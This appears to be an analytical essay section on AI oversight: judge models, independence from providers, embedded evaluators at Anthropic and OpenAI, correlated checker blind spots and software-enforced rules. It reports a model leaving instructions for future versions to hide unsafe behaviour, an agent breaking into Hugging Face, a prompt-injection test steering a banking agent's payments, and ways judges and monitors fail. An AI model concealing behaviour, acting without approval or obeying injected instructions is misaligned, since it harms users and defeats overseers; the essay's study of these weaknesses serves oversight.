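Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, applies the law more modestly, arguing that a single audit is inadequate as the only form of oversight because AI agents keep choosing new courses of action. Janssen describes this as a qualitative application of Ashby's law, not a proof. An audit could still have a lasting effect if it led the company to install a permanent block, which would work more like the tortoise's shell.

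Janssen's main argument is closer to the version of the law about information. Suppose one agent reads confidential files about a business deal and another sends a message to a trading desk. The company allows both actions but forbids passing information from the files to the traders. If the log records only that the two actions happened, an overseer who relies on it may be unable to tell a breach from an innocent case, however many responses the overseer has.

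Janssen therefore wants records to show what kind of data each event involved and how one event led to another. Some legal findings would require this information, but it would not guarantee good oversight, since a record can be false or a supervisor can ignore it. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions from different kinds of record, but has not yet reported results.

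### What a judge model needs to see

An experiment from October 2026 gives some evidence on what overseers need. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) treated judge models (AI models that assess the outputs of other AI systems) as regulators in Ashby's sense and varied what they could see.

In one case, a user asked about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI system answered that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a price range.

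Kumar and colleagues then tested three judges on whether claims agreed with source documents, using a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The more expensive judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing documents. This agrees with the information version of the law, since a judge cannot use information it does not receive.

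Next, an AI system revised its own answers after receiving the judge's report. On a test of following instructions, a program checked 1,664 requirements across 1,080 responses. The system met 84% of the requirements before revising. After one revision, the results were:

| What the system received before revising | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| A report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
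| A request to revise, with no report | 87% |
| A report from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| The program's exact list of failed requirements | 90% |

When the system received reports from the judge that had not seen the instructions, it fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements it had previously met. With no report, it fixed 98 failures and broke 56 requirements. In a smaller test with three rounds of revision, that judge's reports reduced the share of requirements met from 85.1% to 68.3%.

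The harm was less clear on other tasks. In question answering, accuracy fell from 77% to 73% with an uninformed judge and to 74% with no report, too small a difference to tell the two conditions apart. In arithmetic, the uninformed judge's effect could have been due to chance, and a bare request to revise reduced accuracy the most, from 88% to 69%. Kumar and colleagues later repeated the tests with a judge from another company. The system again performed worse with uninformed reports on all three tasks, although the arithmetic result was borderline.

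The closest test of requisite variety changed how many of the instructions' requirements the judge could see. With none visible, the share of requirements the system met fell by 12.0 percentage points. With 63% visible, it rose by 4.2 points, and with all visible, by 4.8. The judge needed access to some of the requirements, but the remaining 37% added only 0.6 points. This was a single run, and the partial list was formatted differently from the full one.

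Another result suggests that an overseer can manage with a small amount of well-chosen information. A judge that saw only the most relevant 11% of a source still found 98% of the errors it found with the whole source. A hospital's checker might likewise need the right cardiology report more than the entire patient record.

A channel that could carry more information did not always produce better results. Kumar and colleagues compared ways for an informed judge to report faults:

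| Form of report | Change in requirements met, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | +3.6 |
| List of requirement labels chosen by the judge | +1.3 |
| Written comments | +5.9 |
| No report, just a request to revise | +5.9 |
| The program's exact list of failed requirements | +7.4 |

The program's exact list was the most accurate and helped most, although it used fewer distinct messages than the judge's written comments or list of labels. Kumar and colleagues conclude that capacity is "necessary but far from sufficient", since an overseer can send plenty of information and still be wrong.

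The researchers wrote down 83 specific predictions before running the experiments and tested 81 of them. Of those, 32 met the standard they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. The broad contrast between informed and uninformed judges mostly held up. But whenever they used a quantity from information theory to predict results for individual questions, the prediction failed or they found no effect. The experiments therefore give some support to the idea that an overseer needs the right information, but little support for using Ashby's formula to calculate how much oversight an application needs.

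Kumar and colleagues did not test whether it matters who runs the judge. A provider's judge might do as well as the hospital's own if it were given the patient's notes and the hospital's requirements, and a judge run by the hospital could make the summaries worse if it had neither.

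## What it means for oversight to be independent of the provider

A hospital might prefer its own judge model to the provider's even if both found the same errors, because the provider could change its judge, switch it off or keep quiet about the results. But the hospital would gain less if it rented the judge from the same provider, or if the judge missed the mistakes that the summariser tended to make. "Independent" can mean at least four things here:

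- Institutional independence means that someone other than the provider appoints and pays the overseer.
- Informational independence means that the overseer can learn the facts without the provider's permission.
- Technical independence means that the check runs outside the provider's systems.
- Statistical independence means that the check fails on different occasions from the model it checks.

A check can have any one of these without the rest. Here is an imaginary case of each for the tool that summarises doctors' notes:

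| Independence | The check | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | A health ministry appoints and pays inspectors. | They see only the reports the provider sends, and analyse them with the provider's own model on its servers. |
| Informational | A consultant gets notes and summaries directly from hospitals. | The provider hired the consultant, who compares the documents using the provider's model on its servers. |
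| Technical | A small checking model runs on the hospital's computers. | The provider made it from the same data as the summariser, and it sees only the extracts the provider selects. |
| Statistical | A program compares each dose with a medical database. | The provider owns the program, runs it on its own servers and decides which summaries it checks. |

Most real checks are only partly independent. Duke's review of its search tool, for example, was independent of the model's provider, but it left Duke, the deployer, to judge itself. Wang's proposal to give deployers the final say over an AI system's actions carries the same risk.

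### Sawaf's argument for a separate judge

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that nearly all current oversight of AI fails because it depends on the provider. The argument has four steps:

1. Governing means having authority over someone else. A football team cannot referee its own match, and drivers cannot issue their own licences. A company that oversees its own AI is therefore not governing it.
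2. AI threats lie on a spectrum. At one end, a user believes a false answer. In the middle, people misuse a model deliberately. At the far end, an AI system takes serious actions that nobody approved. An adequate scheme has to work at every point.
3. Existing schemes all rely on the provider's cooperation, which becomes less reliable as the threats become more severe.
4. Adequate oversight therefore needs a judge that is separate from the system and its provider.

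Sawaf proposes a "judgment layer" between the AI system and its users. It would receive each request before the model does, and each answer or action before it takes effect. An outside body would run the layer under rules written by governments, and other parties could inspect its decisions. It would have to work as fast as the AI system, unlike an auditor who examines a company's books once a year.

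The first step is partly about whether to call providers' safety work "governance". That matters little, because Sawaf accepts that the work is valuable and should continue. Sawaf also gives a better reason for separating oversight from the provider, which is verification. Even if a provider's internal checks worked perfectly, outsiders would have only the provider's word for it.

Sawaf adds that a system that evaluates itself will tend to fail at its task and at the evaluation together, because the evaluator and the system share a "substrate". That could mean the same company, the same computers or the same model, and each raises a different problem. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Sawaf criticises, a model learns from its own feedback on whether its answers follow written principles, so a fault in the model could easily affect the feedback. A provider's dose database would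 not share that fault. Moving a check to another company does not ensure that it fails on different occasions from the system it checks, since different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

### Cooperation that the law compels

Sawaf sorts existing schemes into three groups. In the first, providers set their own safety thresholds, run their own tests and decide whether the results are good enough. In the second, laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on what providers report about their models. The third offers companies incentives to be honest. The economist Roland Fryer, for example, suggests letting each AI company choose from a menu of rules designed so that its choice reveals how risky the company is. Sawaf objects that a company could refuse to choose, or might not know that its own system had become dangerous.

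As an example of cooperation failing, Sawaf cites an open letter of March 2023 that asked AI companies to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4. None did, but the letter had no legal force. The EU's AI Office can compel providers to cooperate, though its powers took effect only in August 2026, three months after the date on Sawaf's paper. Sawaf argues that a stricter law would still depend on providers' reports. A regulator that can run its own tests on the model would depend less on those reports, although it would still need the provider to give it the right model.

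Oversight in the paper's own precedents also relies on companies' cooperation. Sawaf cites financial audits, bank supervision and drug approval as fields where experience showed that companies should not judge themselves. Yet companies keep the accounts that auditors examine, and usually pay the auditors. Drug makers run or pay for most of the trials whose results regulators assess. Under the Basel III international banking rules, large banks can use their own models to calculate some of their risks if a supervisor has approved the models. The law penalizes these companies for refusing access or lying. These cases are good evidence for giving overseers legal powers, but they do not show that oversight has to work without the company's help.

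Sawaf's judgment layer would need such powers too. A provider that hosts its own model would have to send all its traffic through the layer, but could secretly leave a way to bypass it. Someone would have to inspect the provider's systems to rule this out.

### A test that almost everything fails

Sawaf's test is pass or fail, and success at one point on the spectrum does not count toward another. A check that catches 90% of the errors in patients' summaries but cannot stop an agent that breaks into other companies' computers would fail, just as having no check would, even though a hospital would still want that check.

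Bank supervision would fail an equally strict test, since supervised banks sometimes collapse. Sawaf's own proposal would also have trouble passing. Under it, the layer would not cover models that people run locally or in isolated settings, which are left to software distribution and terms of use. But a criminal who downloads an open-weight model and uses it for cyberattacks is deliberately misusing it, and deliberate misuse is in the middle of the spectrum, so the layer passes only if such cases don't count.

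The spectrum is still useful for finding gaps. A regulator could ask which threats each measure covers and how much of the harm it prevents, then look for what remains. Sawaf says that combining existing measures doesn't help because they all depend on the provider. I expect the combination to help a good deal, because a provider that hides a test result from a regulator can't stop a hospital from comparing a summary with its own notes.

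### What the layer could not see

Sawaf writes that serious oversight has to reach the reasoning inside an AI system, where harmful abilities operate. The proposed layer, however, monitors the system's inputs and outputs. Sawaf leaves the technical details to a later paper, so it is unclear how the layer would reach that reasoning.

Some dangers appear before a model has any users. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Finding this requires access to what happened in training. An oversight layer between the finished product and its users would come too late, and it would not stop anyone from stealing the model's weights.

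The layer would also lack information from outside the conversation. As in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, it would not have access to the attachment that makes an email harmful.

Another question is who would oversee the layer. Sawaf wants its decisions to be open to inspection but doesn't settle who would run it, where they would get their authority or how countries would coordinate. These questions are hard to postpone, because whoever ran the layer could read everyone's requests and block any answer. A mistake in one layer that served several providers would affect all their customers. Governments also use AI themselves. If the US government wrote the rules for a layer that checked the Pentagon's use of Claude, it would be judging its own conduct, which Sawaf's first step rules out.

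The paper does not test the layer empirically and treats that as a separate research project. Its main case, OpenAI's plan to allow adult content despite alarm among its safety staff, comes from a single newspaper report, and Sawaf presents it only as an illustration. Sawaf gives good reasons to want someone outside the provider to verify its claims, but much weaker reasons to think this design would achieve that.

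### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Sawaf thinks the field is wrong to treat access and independence as alternatives. In late 2026, two providers began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, and the terms of those arrangements show how hard it is to get both access and independence.

One of the evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it explained that AI companies had given it some non-public access and computing credits, but that it had no formal arrangements or commitments about access yet. Its staff helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by an agent running on OpenAI's models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had a total of six days on site. They had so much material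 that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

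Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

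METR has the highest of three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, investigate a narrow topic and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

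The terms for Apollo below come from UA.News and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi that quotes Apollo's and OpenAI's statements at length. The terms for Transluce come from its own post, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Four claims about whether models subvert oversight | The quality and coverage of selected alignment tests |
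| Length | Not announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only agreed models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI authorises | A handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories that it defined in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
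| Other publication terms | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what staff say | Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the lack of confirmation limits the conclusions.

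Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but the public will read only about released ones. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above OpenAI's managers but still within OpenAI's own structure. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, so readers can at least judge how much access Transluce had.

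Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". METR's assessment at OpenAI is narrower than METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in the same story (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. thezvi welcomes the projects but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

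### What redaction does to a finding

An earlier METR project shows what an outsider with deep access can and cannot tell the public. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

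Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and list what it could not discuss, but readers cannot check its reasoning. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is competent and has less reason to mislead them.

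Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement, in which he adds that this study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. Because those evaluators have narrower redaction rules, METR's later reports may include more evidence.

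METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data, and this access let it disagree with the company on a specific point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less information.

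### Who chooses and pays

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed the terms with them, while a bank doesn't choose its examiners or negotiate what they may see. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

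An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it is unpaid. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's own rules, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, and a paid contract makes that harder to guarantee.

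Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its work to make models safer, though it also plans to publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could be very useful to OpenAI, but it gives the public little reason to treat Goodfire as an overseer.

METR has unusually good access at Anthropic, but only with the company's consent and on its equipment. A university researcher who tests a released model can publish anything but cannot see how the company trained it. The EU's AI Office comes closer to combining access with independence, because it has a legal right to information and no provider appoints its staff. It has had its powers for only four months, and whether it gets access as deep as METR's depends on how it uses them.

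### Licensed private overseers

Governments could also authorise private organisations to oversee providers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which these organisations would certify that developers of the most advanced models meet a heightened standard of care. In exchange, certified developers would get protection from tort claims over harm that users cause by misusing their models.

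Ball, who also co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies instead of models, doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. Under Ball's proposal, government would authorise several private certifiers, which could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Nobody yet knows the best way to oversee AI developers, so Ball wants to try different methods side by side. The certifiers could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

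This would give overseers authority that doesn't depend on the provider inviting them. A certifier that did poor work would have to answer to the government. But if developers can choose among certifiers, they may prefer the most lenient one, and certifiers may relax their standards to win customers. Ball recognises this danger and includes safeguards against it. A regulator could reduce it further by assigning certifiers to companies and paying the certifiers from a common fund, similar to the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer.

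Whether companies join would depend on what the legal protection is worth. Suppose certification costs a developer $5 million a year. If it expects to pay $20 million a year in damages over users' misuse, it has good reason to join. If it expects to pay only $1 million because courts rarely hold developers responsible, it will probably stay out. A reckless company might also stay out because it could not meet the standard. Hadfield and Clark's earlier proposal for "regulatory markets" avoids this problem by requiring companies to buy the services of a licensed private regulator.

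The protection would leave people harmed by misuse with weaker claims against a certified developer. The threat of a lawsuit would then do less to keep the developer careful, so the certifier's competence would matter more. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws would remain.

Ball's scheme applies to developers of frontier models. A certifier might check how a provider trained its model, protected it from theft and monitored its use, but someone else would still have to compare a hospital's summaries with the cardiologist's notes.

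## When the checks are themselves built on foundation models

Doctors could compare every AI summary with the cardiologist's notes, but that would use up much of the time the tool saves, so a hospital may want a judge model to do most of the comparing. It could also buy a guardrail model, which *LPG* (2026) describes as a lightweight classifier that screens prompts and responses against a list of safety categories. Hospitals and software companies usually rent these models from a provider or adapt open-weight ones, so the checker usually comes from the same small group of companies as the tool and may have the same weaknesses.

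The customer may not know that the two are related. Developers often train a small model on text that a larger one has written. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour such a model if they or a related model wrote its training text. A hospital could therefore buy a summariser from one company and a judge from another and still get a biased judge, if the first company had trained the summariser on text from the second company's models.

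### A worked example

Suppose the notes tool makes a serious mistake in 5% of summaries and the checker misses 10% of mistakes. In 10,000 summaries there will be 500 mistakes. If the checker is equally likely to miss any of them, 50 will get past it, which is 0.5% of all summaries.

Now suppose that half of the tool's mistakes come from blind spots the checker shares, and that the checker misses all of those and 10% of the rest. It then misses 250 mistakes from the shared blind spots and 25 others. That makes 275, or 2.75% of summaries, five and a half times as many as before.

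If *s* is the share of the tool's mistakes that come from shared blind spots, then:

share of summaries with an undetected mistake = 5% × (*s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*))

Even a small overlap matters. If *s* is only 0.1, the result is 0.95%, nearly double the original figure.

The checker's supplier could honestly advertise a 10% miss rate in all of these cases if it had tested the checker on other systems' mistakes. The hospital needs to know how many of its own tool's mistakes the checker misses.

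### How judges treat their own and related models

In their work on shared mistakes, Goel and colleagues also tested nine models as judges. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions in two forms. The multiple-choice form had an answer key, so they used it to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its answers matched each judge's. The judges then marked the same models' written answers right or wrong without a key. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks.

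Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher marks. After Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%. The study does not establish that similarity causes the higher marks, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

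*Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closer to the hospital's problem. It had six models check answers to questions about medical images. All the answers were wrong, so every one a model accepted was a missed error. Across 122,364 judgments, all six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for each model's general leniency.

A checker's value also depends on how good the original answers were. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the gain in accuracy from discarding every answer that a checking model rejects and trying again. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and 80% of the answers the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 10 percentage points. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a checker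 in the same family, and most from one in another family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own answers were more similar to those of the model they were checking.

Better models were not better at checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that a second check by the same model added little partly because newer models already check their work as they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Checking helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered.

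Hiding who wrote an answer does not seem to stop a model from favoring its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The researchers expected this bias to rise when they told the judges which model had written each answer, but it fell by about 8%. Removing the written marking criteria did not weaken the bias.

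AI judges may favour answers from their own model family because that text is easier for them to predict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open-weight models. Although no model judged its own answers, each family's judge gave its own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. A judge typically assigned each token of its own family's text about twice the probability it gave to other text, and allowing for this reduced the measured bias by 61%. But the order of the answers mattered more than family. When the researchers swapped the two answers in a pair, the judges picked a different winner 55.4% of the time.

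The bias may not appear in every task. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, used leading models to judge one another and found no strong evidence that they were more lenient towards models from their own families. Goel, Lu, Awuni and their colleagues all used open-weight judges, most of them now old, so their estimates of the bias may not apply to the best current models.

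### Whether another provider's judge helps

A hospital could try to avoid this bias by using a judge from a different provider. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this idea on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

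Some of that gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, rather than from mixing models. Where complete records existed, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. A small Google model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song ran each review three times. The 56.7% was the best result for a mixed pair and the worst was 44.7%, while pairs of Claude reviews ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%. A program scored the reviews by matching line numbers and keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand.

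*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* found less benefit from using different model families. Replacing a Qwen checker with one from Google's Gemma family changed the share of correct verdicts by only 2.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. When judges from the two families were both wrong about a claim, they gave the same wrong verdict in 115 of 124 cases.

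The newest models may be especially poor checks on one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases where the right choice was known. The three were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Across all six leading models in the study, the errors of models from different providers were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Google models (0.40).

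The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, which makes the small models more independent. But an independent checker is of little use if it makes too many mistakes, and the small models were right only about 66% of the time. When Hossain and colleagues added five of them to the six leading models, a majority vote was right in 91.5% of cases. A vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok was right in 93.3%.

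Adding more judges does not get around this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task similar to checking a summary against a note. The nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on one dataset, against 71.8% for the best single judge, and on another the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 percentage points. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, and people often disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable.

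Other results are more encouraging. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across families. The panel also beat every individual judge. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that leading models with similar overall scores made different kinds of mistakes. On research tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often accepted partial reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting.

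A judge from another provider is therefore usually better than the model that wrote the summary, but the benefit varies too much for a hospital to assume its size. The hospital could instead measure how many of the tool's mistakes the judge also misses. If doctors checked 800 summaries from a tool with a 5% error rate, they would find about 40 mistakes. A judge that missed 10% of them would overlook about 4, while one that shared half the tool's blind spots and missed 10% of the other mistakes would overlook about 22, a difference large enough to detect even in this small test.

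### Rules that ordinary software can enforce

Some rules can be applied without interpreting language. A program can compare a payment with a spending limit, look up whether a doctor may open a record, or refuse any action that is not on an approved list. It needs no foundation model, so it cannot inherit one's blind spots. But to apply a rule that a summary must include everything important, a checker has to understand the notes being summarized.

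In 2026 several writers argued that companies should rely more on ordinary software to control what AI agents do. *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion piece in The Next Web, uses a standard from a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which says that the component that decides whether an action may go ahead must be tamperproof, check every action, and be small enough for people to verify completely. A foundation model fails this test because text it reads can change how it behaves and nobody can inspect billions of parameters. The article proposes that the model should only request actions. A small program outside the model would check each request against the company's policy and the agent's permissions, and keep a log.

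*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) makes a mathematical argument for the same design. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can always determine whether a program's behaviour will break a given rule. But software can easily check one requested action at a time, for instance by looking up whether the agent has permission to send email. The theorem rules out a perfect general test, but it does not establish how often an imperfect one will fail. McCann, who works for a company called Mashin, accepts that several imperfect filters together can be safe enough for many uses.

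Another advantage of controls outside a model is that they can survive fine-tuning that removes the model's own safeguards, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules for an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant for cars, and an assistant that looks up patients' records and orders medication. It estimates that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%, and that 88 of those 93 need only simple checks. The share was lower for the medical assistant, at 34 of 57, or about 60%. AI models wrote the medical rules because the original test had none, so a real hospital's rules might give a different result.

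Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without these checks. When the medical assistant had the rules only in its instructions, it broke at least one enforceable rule in 23% of ordinary tasks and in 62% of tasks where a user tried to make it break one. The software blocked every such violation, but this result was guaranteed because the same checks counted the violations. The effect on the assistant's work is more informative. It completed 67% of ordinary tasks with the checks and 59% without them. The researchers suggest that the error messages from blocked actions helped the agent find a permitted way to finish the task.

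### What ordinary software misses

The rules that Hong and colleagues could not turn into code concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One rule barred the airline's agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Code could block compensation until the customer typed the word "compensation", but that would also block it for a customer who asked for "money back".

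Code also can't catch most mistakes in the notes tool. It could check that every sentence in a summary links to a real note, or compare each dose with a database. If the hospital stored the severity of a heart condition in a fixed field, code could catch a summary that gave a different severity. But it could not determine whether a sentence fairly summarized a cardiologist's free-text note, or whether a missing detail mattered.

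A rule can also be wrong. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn companies' written policies into draft rules that ordinary software could enforce. One draft rule required the agent to verify a customer's identity before using any tool, which blocked the tools it needed to do so. Automatic tests repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer because of such defects. With the finished rules, the share of the agent's record changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer.

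Even a correct rule allows harmful actions that meet its conditions. In one test by Yu and colleagues, documents contained hidden instructions telling a banking agent to send money to an attacker. The software blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent the money to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed. Rules also cover only the routes that someone has thought of, so a check on outgoing email doesn't stop patient data from leaving through a web browser.

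### Cost, delay and false alarms

Ordinary software is much faster than a model. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed guardrails for simulated robots, and its figures for delay appear in this table:

| | Ordinary software | Small guardrail model | Design that calls a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay per task | Practically none | 0.12–0.60 seconds | 7.6–22.8 seconds |
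| Main cost | Writing and maintaining the rules | One short model call per check | One or more longer model calls per check |
| Typical false alarm | A legitimate case that the rule's author did not foresee | Acceptable text that resembles a violation | Correct work that the model misunderstands |

A hospital that prepares summaries overnight can wait 20 seconds for each one, but an agent that takes hundreds of steps may not be able to wait that long at every step. Yu and colleagues also tried a language model as the checker for the airline's agent. It needed 347 extra model calls over 250 simulated conversations, and the conversations took 74% longer on average. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that a company pays for a model's tokens at every decision, but pays no such charge for rules once they are written. Writing the rules can be expensive, though. Hong and colleagues left out ten medical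 rules that code could enforce, such as the right dosage units for each drug, because they had no medical expert to supply the details.

Models used as checks also miss more violations than their price might suggest. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), three ready-made guards, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, missed 10% to 17% of actions that broke a written policy. A guard trained for the task missed about 8%.

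False alarms can make a checker useless even if it catches most mistakes, because doctors may start ignoring it. Suppose the checker in the worked example also flags 5% of the 9,500 good summaries, giving 475 false alarms. If its misses are independent of the tool's mistakes, it correctly flags 450 bad summaries, and about half of its warnings are false. If it shares half the tool's blind spots, it correctly flags only 225, and about two-thirds of its warnings are false.

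Choosing a judge from another provider can introduce new false alarms. In Song's experiment, about 9% of the false alarms from other providers' reviewers seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of those the reviewer flagged a real product or feature as nonexistent. A judge with older training data might similarly flag a new drug as nonexistent. Song's count of false alarms is probably too high, because it included genuine faults other than the planted errors.

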